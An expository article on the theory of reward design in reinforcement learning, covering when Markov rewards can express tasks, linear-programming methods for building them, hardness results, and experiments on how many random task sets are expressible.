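# Do reward functions built for a given task make reinforcement-learning agents learn it? The experimental evidence

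## What it means for a reward function to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries actions without being shown which are right, observes where they lead and what rewards follow, and over time shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Some problems, such as games with a score, come with rewards. In most others, a designer has to write them, usually by starting from an idea of how the agent should behave and looking for numbers that will produce that behaviour.

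A reward function can fail to teach an agent the intended task in at least three ways. There may be no reward function that fits the behaviour the designer has in mind. A suitable one may exist, but the agent may not learn from it in a reasonable time. Or the agent may learn the behaviour but fail to maintain it when its surroundings change. The best-developed theory concerns the first problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some very simple tasks have no suitable reward function, and gave an efficient linear-programming method that finds one whenever one exists.

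### Environments, policies and value

In this literature, an *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It doesn't include rewards. Papers often call this a controlled Markov process, and adding rewards makes it a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, and "policy" without qualification means a deterministic one.

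A *reward function* attaches a number to each step. It is a *Markov* reward function if the number depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and on nothing that happened earlier. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γᵗ. The *start-state value* of a policy π is the discounted total it collects on average from the start state,

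V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one.

A toy environment with two states, Left and Right, and two actions, A and B, illustrates this. Either action moves the agent to the other state. The agent starts in Left, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. There are four policies, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the action in Left and the second is the action in Right. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for every A and 0 for every B, policy AA has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and BB has a return of 0. AB receives a reward on every odd-numbered step, for a return of about 5.26, and BA receives one on every even-numbered step, for about 4.74.

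A learning agent does not know any of this in advance. *Q-learning*, the algorithm in many of the experiments on reward design, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry is an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates the entry:

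Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Take α = 0.1 and a table full of zeros. The agent takes A in Left and receives 1, so Q(Left, A) rises to 0.1. It then tries B in Right and receives nothing, but it lands in a state whose best entry is now 0.1, so Q(Right, B) rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. News of a reward travels backwards through the table in this way, a little at a time. In the long run both A entries approach 10 and both B entries approach 9. The difference of 1 between the best and second-best action in a state is the *action gap*. The policy that always picks the action with the highest current entry is the *greedy policy*. During training the agent departs from it now and then to explore.

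With finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee holds only in the finite setting. It also applies only in the limit of infinitely many updates, and real training runs are finite.

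### The task and the reward as separate things

The *reward hypothesis* is the belief that rewards can express any task. Richard Sutton wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Testing the hypothesis requires a description of a goal that isn't already written in terms of rewards, because otherwise the hypothesis is true by definition.

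Abel and colleagues (2021) use a thought experiment to separate what a task is from how a designer conveys it to a learning agent. Alice, the designer, has a task in mind for Bob, the agent. The paper treats reward only as her way of conveying the task to him. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think of the task in whatever terms she likes, but Bob gets only states and rewards. One can then define what counts as a task and ask whether rewards can express it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), by two of the same researchers, puts this idea in linguistic terms, with reward as syntax and a preference among policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two very different sets of numbers can mean the same thing if they rank behaviour identically.

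The simplest definition of a task is a single target policy, and a reward function can always express a task of this kind. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes one that gives a reward of +1 whenever the agent's action matches the target policy and −1 otherwise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore calls the problem "rather trivial" under this definition.

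Specifying only the best behaviour leaves a lot out. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known textbook grid of four by three cells, with one wall, a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not distinguish between walking straight into the fire and idling at the start, a difference most designers would care about. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex problem such as robotics, so the designer also needs the reward to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Subramani and colleagues make the same case and expect a reward that ranks policies correctly to be the better training signal. This prediction about learning is plausible, but the theorems on ranking do not establish it.

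Abel and colleagues work with three richer kinds of task. A *set of acceptable policies*, or SOAP, lists the good policies, and all others count as bad. A *policy ordering* is a full or partial ranking of policies. It can mark some as great, some as tolerable and some as terrible, and leave other pairs unranked. A *trajectory ordering* is a partial ranking of state-action sequences of some fixed length N that all begin in the start state. It can capture instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

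A reward function *expresses* a task (the papers also say "realises") when the values it produces satisfy every constraint the task sets:

| Task | Condition on the reward function |
|---|---|
| SOAP, equal criterion | All good policies have the same start-state value, and every bad policy has a strictly lower one |
| SOAP, range criterion | Every good policy has a strictly higher start-state value than every bad policy; good policies may differ among themselves |
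| Policy ordering | For each ranked pair of policies, the start-state values stand in the same relation (higher, lower or equal) |
| Trajectory ordering | For each ranked pair of sequences, the discounted rewards summed over the N steps stand in the same relation |

Some tasks can be expressed under the range SOAP criterion but not under the equal one. Suppose that in the two-state environment Alice accepts anything except BB, so the good policies are AA, AB and BA. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfies the range criterion, since the good policies have values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and BB has a value of 0. No reward function satisfies the equal criterion. AA and BA tie only if A and B earn the same reward in Left, and AA and AB tie only if they earn the same in Right, but then BB ties with the rest. Although Alice would accept any of the three good policies, a Bob who maximises perfectly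 under the reward that satisfies the range criterion will always end up at AA.

### Tasks that no Markov reward function expresses

For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. Their main example needs only two states. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the good policies are AB and BA and the bad ones are AA and BB. (They compare it to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.)

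In the toy environment, the agent alternates between Left and Right whatever it does, so a policy's value is a fixed weight times its reward in Left plus another fixed weight times its reward in Right. The values of AB and BA have the same sum as the values of AA and BB, because each sum includes each action's reward in each state once, with the same weight. AB and BA therefore cannot both have higher values than AA and BB, so no reward function can express the task under either the equal or the range criterion. The trajectory version fails too, because over two steps the sequences that use each action once have the same combined return as the sequences that repeat an action.

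Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, explains the arithmetic geometrically. A policy's *visitation vector* lists how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so a reward function and a threshold value together define a flat surface that divides the space of visitation vectors in two. The good policies can all lie on one side and the bad ones on the other only if no weighted average of the good vectors equals a weighted average of the bad ones. In the toy environment, the midpoint between AB and BA is also the midpoint between AA and BB, so no flat surface can separate the two pairs.

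Miura separates the right policies from the others with two reward signals, one that pays +1 for each B and one that pays −1, and requires the first total to be at least 2 and the second at least −8. Together these limit the discounted count of B actions to between 2 and 8. The four policies have counts of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, so only the right two pass. The obstacle is therefore the restriction to a single reward number per step.

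The proof of Abel and colleagues' construction method gives a more general reason, which also covers larger environments. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it without lowering its start-state value. If we start with a good policy and keep making such changes, every policy along the way is worth at least as much as the first, so it must also be good. We can therefore get from any good policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, passing only through good policies. But AB and BA differ in both states, and the only policies between them are AA and BB, which are both bad. This argument doesn't depend on the discount factor or the transition probabilities, so no reward function can express the task even if Alice chooses those as well.

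The same reasoning shows that no reward function can express a more natural-sounding task, always moving in the same direction, in a grid where the state is the agent's position. The good policies are always-left, always-right, always-up and always-down, and any two of them differ in every cell. The policies in between mix directions, so they count as bad. Whether "up" is the right move depends on which way the agent has been going, which can't be determined from its position. In the DeepMind blog post that accompanied the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use a variant in which the agent has to circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The two policies pass through the same cells but require different moves in each.

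Some tasks can't be expressed because a good policy and a bad one produce the same behaviour. For example, the toy environment could be changed so that an agent that takes B in Left stays there forever, with BA as the only good policy. No reward function would then make BA better than BB, because both take B in Left and never reach Right, the only state where they differ. Miura excludes such cases by requiring a task to be *consistent*, meaning that no good policy shares its visitation vector with a bad one. Every consistent set of deterministic policies can be expressed if several reward signals and thresholds are available.

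Some failures arise only because policies can differ in cells the agent never visits, so it is worth checking case by case how much of a failure this explains. With a fixed start cell and no randomness in the agent's movements, an always-up agent only ever visits the start cell and the cells directly above it. A policy that goes up in those cells but differs elsewhere ties with always-up under any reward. If Alice accepts all such lookalikes, the straight-line task does have a reward function, which gives +1 for each step that continues outward in a straight line from the start and −1 for any other step. This works because the agent's position shows the direction in which it set off. Accepting lookalikes doesn't help if the start cell is random. It doesn't help in the circling task either, because both policies visit the whole loop.

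The 2021 theorem states only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment has some inexpressible SOAP, is too strong. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any SOAP.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Skalse and Abate consider designers with several reward signals and a rule for trading them off, such as "maximise the first, and use the second only to break ties" or "maximise whichever total is lowest". They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of the signals. Except in degenerate cases, neither example rule meets this condition. Intuitively, the second rule again requires memory, because which reward the agent should collect next may depend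 on how much of each it already has.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. It considers preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries among histories. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility: any two lotteries are comparable; preferences are transitive; mixing both options with the same third option does not change which is better; and for any outcome ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. The fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference, requires that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between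 them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so the preference may shrink but not reverse. The two-state task breaks this fifth axiom, since Alice wants B in Right after A in Left, but A in Right after B in Left. The unreached-state task breaks an earlier assumption, that a preference between policies must rest on some difference in what they bring about. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey these axioms, and should ask whether it ought to. For instance, a designer who regards two outcomes as incomparable violates the first axiom.

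### What the theory assumes and what it leaves to experiment

Abel and colleagues list six assumptions behind their results:

1. Reward functions are Markov and deterministic.
2. The policies of interest are deterministic.
3. The environment is finite.
4. The discount factor belongs to the environment, so the designer does not choose it.
5. The effect of rewards on the learning process is left aside.
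6. Start-state value (or, for trajectories, the return) decides whether a reward function expresses a task.

The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a designer who cares about several starting points can add an artificial start state that leads to each of them with the desired probability. Even if good policies must instead outperform bad ones from every state, no reward function can express the two-state task. Dropping the first assumption changes more, because a reward that can depend on history can use information that position alone does not provide.

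The fifth assumption matters most for anyone who wants to train an agent. Rewards define the task, but they can also help the agent find its way to a solution, a role that Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, describe as leaving "bread crumbs." Their theory covers only how rewards define a task, and they explicitly defer the question of how rewards help an agent learn it.

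A reward function can express a task correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent should walk right along a corridor of twenty cells. One reward function gives 1 on arrival at the far end and 0 before that. Another gives +1 for each step to the right and −1 for anything else. Both make walking right the only optimal policy, so they express the task equally well. Under the first, a Q-learning agent's table contains only zeros until the agent reaches the far end by chance, and the value then has to spread back one cell at a time. Under the second, the agent learns something useful from its first few steps. Theorems about expression don't predict how large this difference will be in a given environment, or whether it will matter within the available training time, so finding out requires training agents.

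Comparing how well agents learn a task under different reward functions requires a measure that does not depend on the reward, because totals earned under two different reward functions are not comparable. Abel and colleagues propose measuring progress against the task itself. When the task is a set of acceptable policies (SOAP), the agent has solved it once its greedy policy is in the set. Until then, one can count the states in which its greedy policy differs from the nearest acceptable policy.

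An experiment on reward design can therefore address three separate questions. The first, existence, is whether any Markov reward function expresses the task in the given environment. A computer can determine this without training an agent. The second, learning, is whether an agent trained on such a reward function arrives at acceptable behaviour, and how much experience it needs. The third, transfer, is whether the behaviour, or the reward function itself, still serves the task in a different environment. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. The corridor's sparse reward expresses the task, but an agent trained on it may not learn acceptable behaviour. Similarly, a reward function that is exactly right in one environment can be wrong in another with the same states and actions.

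## Building the reward function by linear programming

A computer can determine whether a suitable reward function exists, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with the policy's visitation vector as the weights. If the rewards are treated as unknowns, the requirement that one policy be worth more than another is a linear inequality, and a task is a list of such inequalities. A *linear program* is a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Known algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Abel and colleagues turn each of their three kinds of task into a linear program whose solution is a reward function that expresses the task.

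### The algorithm for a set of acceptable policies

The designer supplies the environment, including its transition probabilities, and a list of the good policies. The printed algorithm uses the equal criterion, under which all good policies must tie as optimal. It has five steps:

1. Find the *fringe*. Take each good policy, change its action in one state in every possible way, and keep the resulting policies that are not themselves good.
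2. Compute the visitation vector of every good policy and every fringe policy. Its entry for state s and action a is ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which one finds by solving a set of linear equations.
3. Pick one good policy as a reference and require every other good policy to have the same value: ρ_good · R = ρ_ref · R, where R is the list of unknown rewards.
4. Require every fringe policy to fall short of the reference by at least a margin ε: ρ_fringe · R + ε ≤ ρ_ref · R.
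5. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward function exists.

The constraints include a margin because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities. If the constraints only required fringe policies to be worth no more than good ones, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy them all, since every policy would have the same value. A suitable reward function exists exactly when the largest achievable margin is positive.

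The printed pseudocode puts no limits on the rewards, but the maximisation needs them. If some reward function gives a positive margin, doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the margin has no maximum and a solver will report that the problem is unbounded instead of returning a reward function. Requiring all rewards to lie between −1 and 1 fixes this without excluding any task, because any working reward function can be scaled down to fit. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) state these bounds explicitly in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, in a later linear program aimed at learning speed.

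For the range criterion, one drops the equalities of step 3 and compares every good policy with every fringe policy in step 4.

### Why comparing with the fringe is enough

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The textbook grid with the goal and the fire has nine cells in which the agent must choose among four actions, which makes 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. If only one of them is good, the fringe contains just 27, because there are nine cells to change and three other actions for each. (Abel and colleagues print a smaller upper bound on the fringe, the number of actions times the number of good policies, which would be 4 here. The correct bound is |S|(|A| − 1) times the number of good policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is still polynomial, so their conclusion stands.)

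One can ignore the other 262,116 bad policies because none of them can be better than the good policy if all 27 neighbours are worse. The proof again relies on improving policies one state at a time, which leads to an optimal policy without the value ever falling.

Suppose a reward function makes every good policy better than every fringe policy, and start improving a good policy in this way. The path can't leave the good set, because it would have to move to a fringe policy, which has a lower value. The optimal policy at the end of the path is therefore good. Any bad policy can also be improved until it reaches that same optimal policy. (If several policies are optimal, one can move between them one state at a time without losing value.) This second path must enter the good set at some point, and the last policy before it does is a fringe policy. The bad policy is therefore no better than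 that fringe policy, which is worse than every good policy.

Leaving out the other comparisons also cannot lead to a false conclusion that no suitable reward function exists. The fringe policies are all bad, so the task requires every inequality in the program. If this shorter list of inequalities has no solution, the full list has none either.

### Two tasks in the two-state environment

The toy environment with states Left and Right shows the algorithm at work. With the discount factor of 0.9, the agent's discounted number of visits is always about 5.263 for Left and 4.737 for Right, whatever it does. The four visitation vectors are:

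| Policy | A in Left | B in Left | A in Right | B in Right | Value if A earns 1 and B earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 | 10 |
| AB | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 | 0.526 |
| BA | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 | −0.526 |
| BB | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | −10 |

Suppose the task is to take A always. The only good policy is AA, its fringe is AB and BA, and the program has two inequalities:

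4.737 · [R(Right, A) − R(Right, B)] ≥ ε

5.263 · [R(Left, A) − R(Left, B)] ≥ ε

With rewards between −1 and 1, neither bracket can exceed 2, so the margin cannot exceed 2 × 4.737 ≈ 9.474. A reward of 1 for A and −1 for B achieves this margin. BB ranks worst even though the program doesn't include it, which follows from the fringe argument.

This solution is not unique. In Left, a difference of 1.8 between the two rewards gives the same margin, so the reward for B there could be anything from −1 to −0.8. All of these reward functions are optimal for the program. It maximises a gap in start-state value between whole policies, which is not the same as making the right action easy to learn in each state.

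If the task is instead to use each action in exactly one state, the good policies are AB and BA and the fringe is AA and BB. The constraints require AA and BB together to be worth at least 2ε less than AB and BA together. The two pairs always have the same total value, so the margin ε cannot be positive. The largest margin the solver can find is zero, for instance by setting all rewards to zero, and the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

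Only the range criterion allows the task "anything except BB", so the best margin for that task is zero under the equal criterion and 9.474 under the range criterion.

### Rankings of policies and of trajectories

For a policy ordering, Abel and colleagues compute the visitation vector of each policy in the ranking and write one constraint for each ranked pair, with a margin where one policy must be strictly better. They don't need a fringe, because the ranking determines which policies to compare. The program is large only when the designer's ranking is long, but a full ranking may have to cover all |A|^|S| policies.

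Without the fringe, finding that a partial ranking is expressible doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is one the designer ranked highly, or ranked at all. Suppose that in the two-state environment Alice ranks AA above BB and BB above AB, and leaves BA unranked. One reward function that fits this ranking gives −1 for A in Left, 2 for A in Right and 0 for B in either state. AA then has a value of 4.21, BB 0 and AB −5.26. But BA has a value of 9.47, so an agent that maximises reward will choose the one policy Alice didn't rank. Every other reward function that fits her ranking has the same result, because BA's value exceeds AA's by exactly as much as BB's exceeds AB's.

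The linear program for trajectory orderings is the simplest. The discounted return of a given sequence of states and actions is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, so the program doesn't need visitation vectors or the transition probabilities used to compute them.

### What the designer must supply

The versions for sets and rankings of policies do need the transition probabilities, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't know them. The designer also has to know which policies are good. Someone who knows both could often program the agent with a good policy instead of training it. The method makes more sense if the designer can communicate with the agent only through rewards, as in the story of Alice and Bob, or wants to find out whether a reward function can express the task at all. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022), in *On the Expressivity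 of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest the second use, noting that a negative answer can reveal that the agent's states leave out something the task depends on.

The designer also has to list the good policies one by one. The algorithm takes polynomial time in the length of the list, but the list can be exponentially long. In the nine-cell grid, a designer who wants to forbid one action in one cell and permit everything else has to list 3 × 4⁸ = 196,608 policies.

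The list must also include every policy that differs from a good one only in cells the agent never visits. If the agent's moves in the grid are not random and the intended policy visits only four of the nine cells, 4⁵ = 1,024 policies produce the same behaviour. If Alice lists only one of them, some of the others fall in the fringe and force the margin to zero. The algorithm would then report that the task is inexpressible, when in fact the list is incomplete.

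The method relies on rewards that can take any value in a continuous range. Abel and colleagues prove that the policy-ordering problem becomes NP-hard if the designer restricts rewards to a few values, such as 0 and 1, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof covers rewards that depend only on the next state, and it does not establish whether the problem is also NP-hard for sets of acceptable policies.

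The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a ranking of policies. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each containing three statements about true-or-false variables, and asks whether the variables can be set so that every clause contains at least one true statement. In the translation, the agent makes a single choice, which leads at random to one of several end states, so the value of each choice is an average of end-state rewards. Each variable has one end state, and its negation has another. Ranking constraints force one of the two to earn 1 and the other 0, which sets the variable to true or false. A further constraint for each clause ensures that at least one of its statements is true. Finding the rewards therefore means solving the puzzle. If fractional rewards are allowed, the difficulty disappears, because a reward of ½ for every variable and every negation satisfies all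 the constraints.

### Permitted actions and the smallest change to a reward

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) avoids the long list by having the designer specify which actions the agent may take in each state, so forbidding one action in one cell takes a single line. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits.

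For this kind of task, there is rarely any doubt that a suitable reward function exists. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes the admissible policies optimal, as long as the agent always has a permitted action available. Skalse and Abate prove a converse: a set of policies can be exactly the set of optimal ones only if it is defined by which actions are allowed in each state. The task of using each action in exactly one state can't be defined this way. Including both AB and BA would require allowing both actions in both states, which would also admit AA and BB.

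Banihashem and colleagues ask a harder question. They assume that the environment already has a reward function, that changing it is costly, and that the original rewards still measure how well the agent performs. The designer looks for new rewards R that minimise

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λ · (the agent's score under R̄),

where R̄ is the original reward function, the first term is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of rewards, and λ sets how much performance matters. A policy's score is its discounted return times 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average of reward per step. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score under the new rewards is within ε of the best. All such policies have to be admissible, and the designer counts on the worst of them.

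This condition is weaker than both criteria of Abel and colleagues. It requires some good policy to beat all the bad ones by ε, but other good policies may do badly. Under this condition, the task of using each action once is easy, because the designer can aim for AB and ignore BA.

The weaker condition makes the problem hard, however. For one fixed target policy, the constraints on the rewards are linear, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a change provably close to the smallest possible. When any admissible policy will do, the designer must also choose a target from exponentially many policies, each with its own constraints. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard even if performance is ignored (λ = 0). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a change within a certain factor of the smallest possible one, where the factor grows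 almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

Their proof uses the *exact cover* problem. Given 3k items and a collection of three-item groups, one must decide whether some k of the groups contain every item exactly once. The proof turns each item into a state with an attractive forbidden action, and each permitted action there leads to a state representing a group that contains the item. Raising the reward at a group's state makes a permitted action attractive for all three of its items. An additional state, where a forbidden action leads to a random group, limits how much the designer can raise these rewards in total. Many duplicates of the other states increase the penalty for changing rewards anywhere else. If some k groups together cover all the items, the solution with the lowest penalty is then to raise the rewards at those groups' states.

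This difficulty disappears when actions do not affect where the agent goes next, as in the two-state environment, because the designer can then treat each state separately. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the designer forbids A in Right, and ε is 0.1, nothing needs to change in Left. In Right, the formula of Banihashem and colleagues lowers the reward for A from 1 to about 0.39 and raises the reward for B from 0 to about 0.61. The gap of 0.21, multiplied by the share of discounted time that the agent spends in Right (0.474), gives the required 0.1. Splitting the change equally between the two actions keeps the new rewards closer to the original ones than changing only one would, because Euclidean distance penalises one large change more than two moderate ones.

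### A local search and its simulations

For general environments, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search called Constrain&Optimize. It starts with the admissible policy that scores best under the original rewards and estimates how much the rewards must change for an agent to adopt it. It then goes through the states that policy visits, starting where the policy's action loses the most value compared with the unrestricted optimum. In each state, it temporarily bans the current action, finds the best remaining policy, and estimates the required reward change again. If the objective improves, the ban becomes permanent and the search continues from the new policy. The search stops when no single ban helps. It must eventually stop because permanent bans are never lifted, but it may not find the best solution.

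They tested the search in three small grid environments, with a discount factor of 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1:

- In the cliff environment, the goal pays 20 and every other step costs 1. Moves onto cells at the edge of a cliff are forbidden.
- In the action-hacking environment, three goals pay 50, 10 and 5. The designer knows that someone may tamper with the action that leads to the richest goal, and forbids it.
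- In the grass-and-mud environment, two goals pay 50 each. Grass cells pay 10, but the designer wants to protect the grass and forbids stepping on it.

The table gives the objective for each approach; lower is better. QGreedy is a baseline that picks the admissible policy that minimizes the largest loss of value in any one visited state. The last column shows the original optimal policy, which breaks the rules in all three environments and is included only for reference.

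| Environment | Best-scoring admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain&Optimize | Original optimum (not admissible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 | −2.04 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 | −9.54 |

In the cliff environment, the search keeps its starting policy, which takes a longer route to the goal, away from the edge. QGreedy's policy goes back and forth between the start and the cell below it, which is admissible but useless. In the action-hacking environment, the search steers the agent to the goal with a reward of 5, although the one with a reward of 10 is also permitted, because this requires a smaller change to the rewards. In the grass-and-mud environment, it also sends the agent to the other goal, which takes less change to make attractive, and so loses some return under the original rewards. A lower objective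 therefore doesn't always mean better behaviour, because the designer is trading performance against the size of the change.

Banihashem and colleagues also varied λ and ε, and report that the search consistently did better than both admissible baselines. The comparison with the best-scoring admissible policy is a weak test, because the search starts from that policy and moves only when the objective falls, so it can never do worse. Its advantage over QGreedy is more informative, since the procedure does not guarantee it. Neither comparison shows how far the results are from the true optimum, and three hand-built grids provide little evidence about larger environments.

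The simulations also involve no learning. The agent receives a complete model of the environment, including the new rewards, and computes a near-optimal policy offline, without exploring or learning the rewards from experience. The numbers in the table measure how easily a designer can redirect a competent planner. They don't show whether a Q-learning agent would reach the same policy, or how long it would take. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by contrast, Devidze (2024) trains agents on designed rewards and tracks their performance from episode to episode. Abel and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent on a reward function produced by their linear program.

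## How many randomly chosen tasks have a reward function

A single task with no reward function is enough to prove impossibility, so the theorems don't show whether such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues investigated this by drawing random sets of acceptable policies (SOAPs) and running their linear program on each. The experiment tests only whether a reward function exists for each set, and involves no learning by agents.

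### The sampling experiment

For each data point, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random SOAPs and measured what fraction had a suitable reward function under each of the equal and range criteria. By default, the environment has four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each SOAP contains two good policies. Four states with three actions each allow 3⁴ = 81 policies, so the other 79 count as bad.

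The transition probabilities are random but stay fixed while the SOAPs vary. According to the *Appendix* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, these probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter is one divided by the number of states, which makes very uneven probabilities likely. With four states, about 28% of the probabilities fall below 1%.

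Abel and colleagues then varied six quantities, one at a time:

- the number of actions;
- the number of states, from two to six;
- the discount factor, from 0 to 1;
- the number of good policies in the SOAP, from one to five;
- the entropy of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable the next state is. At zero entropy each action leads to one fixed state, and at the maximum all next states are equally likely. (The formula in the appendix leaves out the probability that should weight each logarithm, but the description matches the usual definition.)
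- the spread of the SOAP, meaning how much the good policies differ from one another. To control it, the experimenters draw one reference policy and derive the others from it. In each state they flip a weighted coin, and if it lands heads they replace the action with a random one. The weight of the coin is the spread.

The paper plots the fractions as curves with 95% confidence intervals but gives no individual values in the text. It reports that the fraction is below 1 in nearly all cases, and that clearly more SOAPs have a reward function under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. It describes a direction for only two of the six curves, reporting that the fraction falls as SOAPs get larger and as they get more spread out. It calls the second trend the most striking and attributes it to the same obstacle as in the two-state task of using each action once.

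Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they happened to draw and may not hold in general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* presents only the curves for SOAP size, entropy and spread, and repeats the warning. According to the appendix, though, changing the default settings shifted the curves up or down but had little effect on their shape.

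### Counting the expressible sets directly

For the default environment, one can calculate the fraction without sampling. The following count is not in the paper. It assumes that every policy can reach every state, which is true if all transition probabilities are positive, as probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution are.

The count relies on Skalse and Abate's result that, for any reward function, each state has a set of allowed actions, and the optimal policies are all the policies that choose only from those sets. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) gives a short proof of this for policies that are optimal from every state.

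The equal criterion looks only at the value from the start state, so one more step is necessary. A policy's shortfall from the best possible start-state value is

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σₛ d^π(s) · [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))],

where s₀ is the start state, d^π(s) is the policy's discounted number of visits to state s, and the bracket is the value lost by taking the policy's action there and acting optimally afterwards. No bracket can be negative. If the policy reaches every state, all the visit counts are positive, so the shortfall is zero only if every bracket is zero. A policy that is optimal from the start must then take an optimal action everywhere.

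A SOAP that satisfies the equal criterion must therefore have this form too. Conversely, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones expresses any set of this form, because every policy outside the set takes a forbidden action in some state it reaches.

A set of two policies has this form only if the policies differ in exactly one state. Each policy differs from 8 of the 80 others in exactly one state, because there are four states to change and two other actions in each. A random pair is therefore expressible with probability 10% (324 of 3,240 pairs).

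Three policies form such a set only if they agree in three states and each take a different action in the fourth. There are four choices for that fourth state and 27 ways to fix the actions in the others, which makes 108 sets. That is about 0.13% of the 85,320 possible triples, so a random sample of 200 would usually contain none. Only 486 of the 1,663,740 sets of four qualify, and no set of five does, because 5 is not a product of whole numbers between 1 and 3.

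The same argument works for other environments. With n states and k actions, each policy has n(k − 1) neighbours among the kⁿ − 1 other policies, so the fraction of expressible pairs is

n(k − 1) / (kⁿ − 1).

The denominator grows exponentially with the number of states, while the numerator grows only in proportion to that number. The table compares the count with the trends that Abel and colleagues describe. All rows except the one on SOAP size are about pairs.

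| Quantity varied | Trend described in the paper | Direct count, if every policy reaches every state |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | None | 27% with two, 10% with three, 4.7% with four |
| States | None | 50% with two, 10% with four, 1.6% with six |
| Discount factor | None | 10% at any value above 0 |
| SOAP size (equal criterion) | Falls | 100%, 10%, 0.13%, 0.03%, 0% for sizes one to five |
| Transition entropy | None | 10% at any value above 0 |
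| Spread | Falls | 98% at 0.1, 59% at 0.5, 11% at 1 |

The row on spread assumes that the SOAP consists of the reference policy and one derived policy, and that the replacement action is chosen at random in each state and may match the original. At low spread, the derived policy usually differs from the reference in at most one state, which makes the SOAP expressible. If the two policies don't differ, the SOAP contains only one policy. This agrees with the steep decline that Abel and colleagues emphasise.

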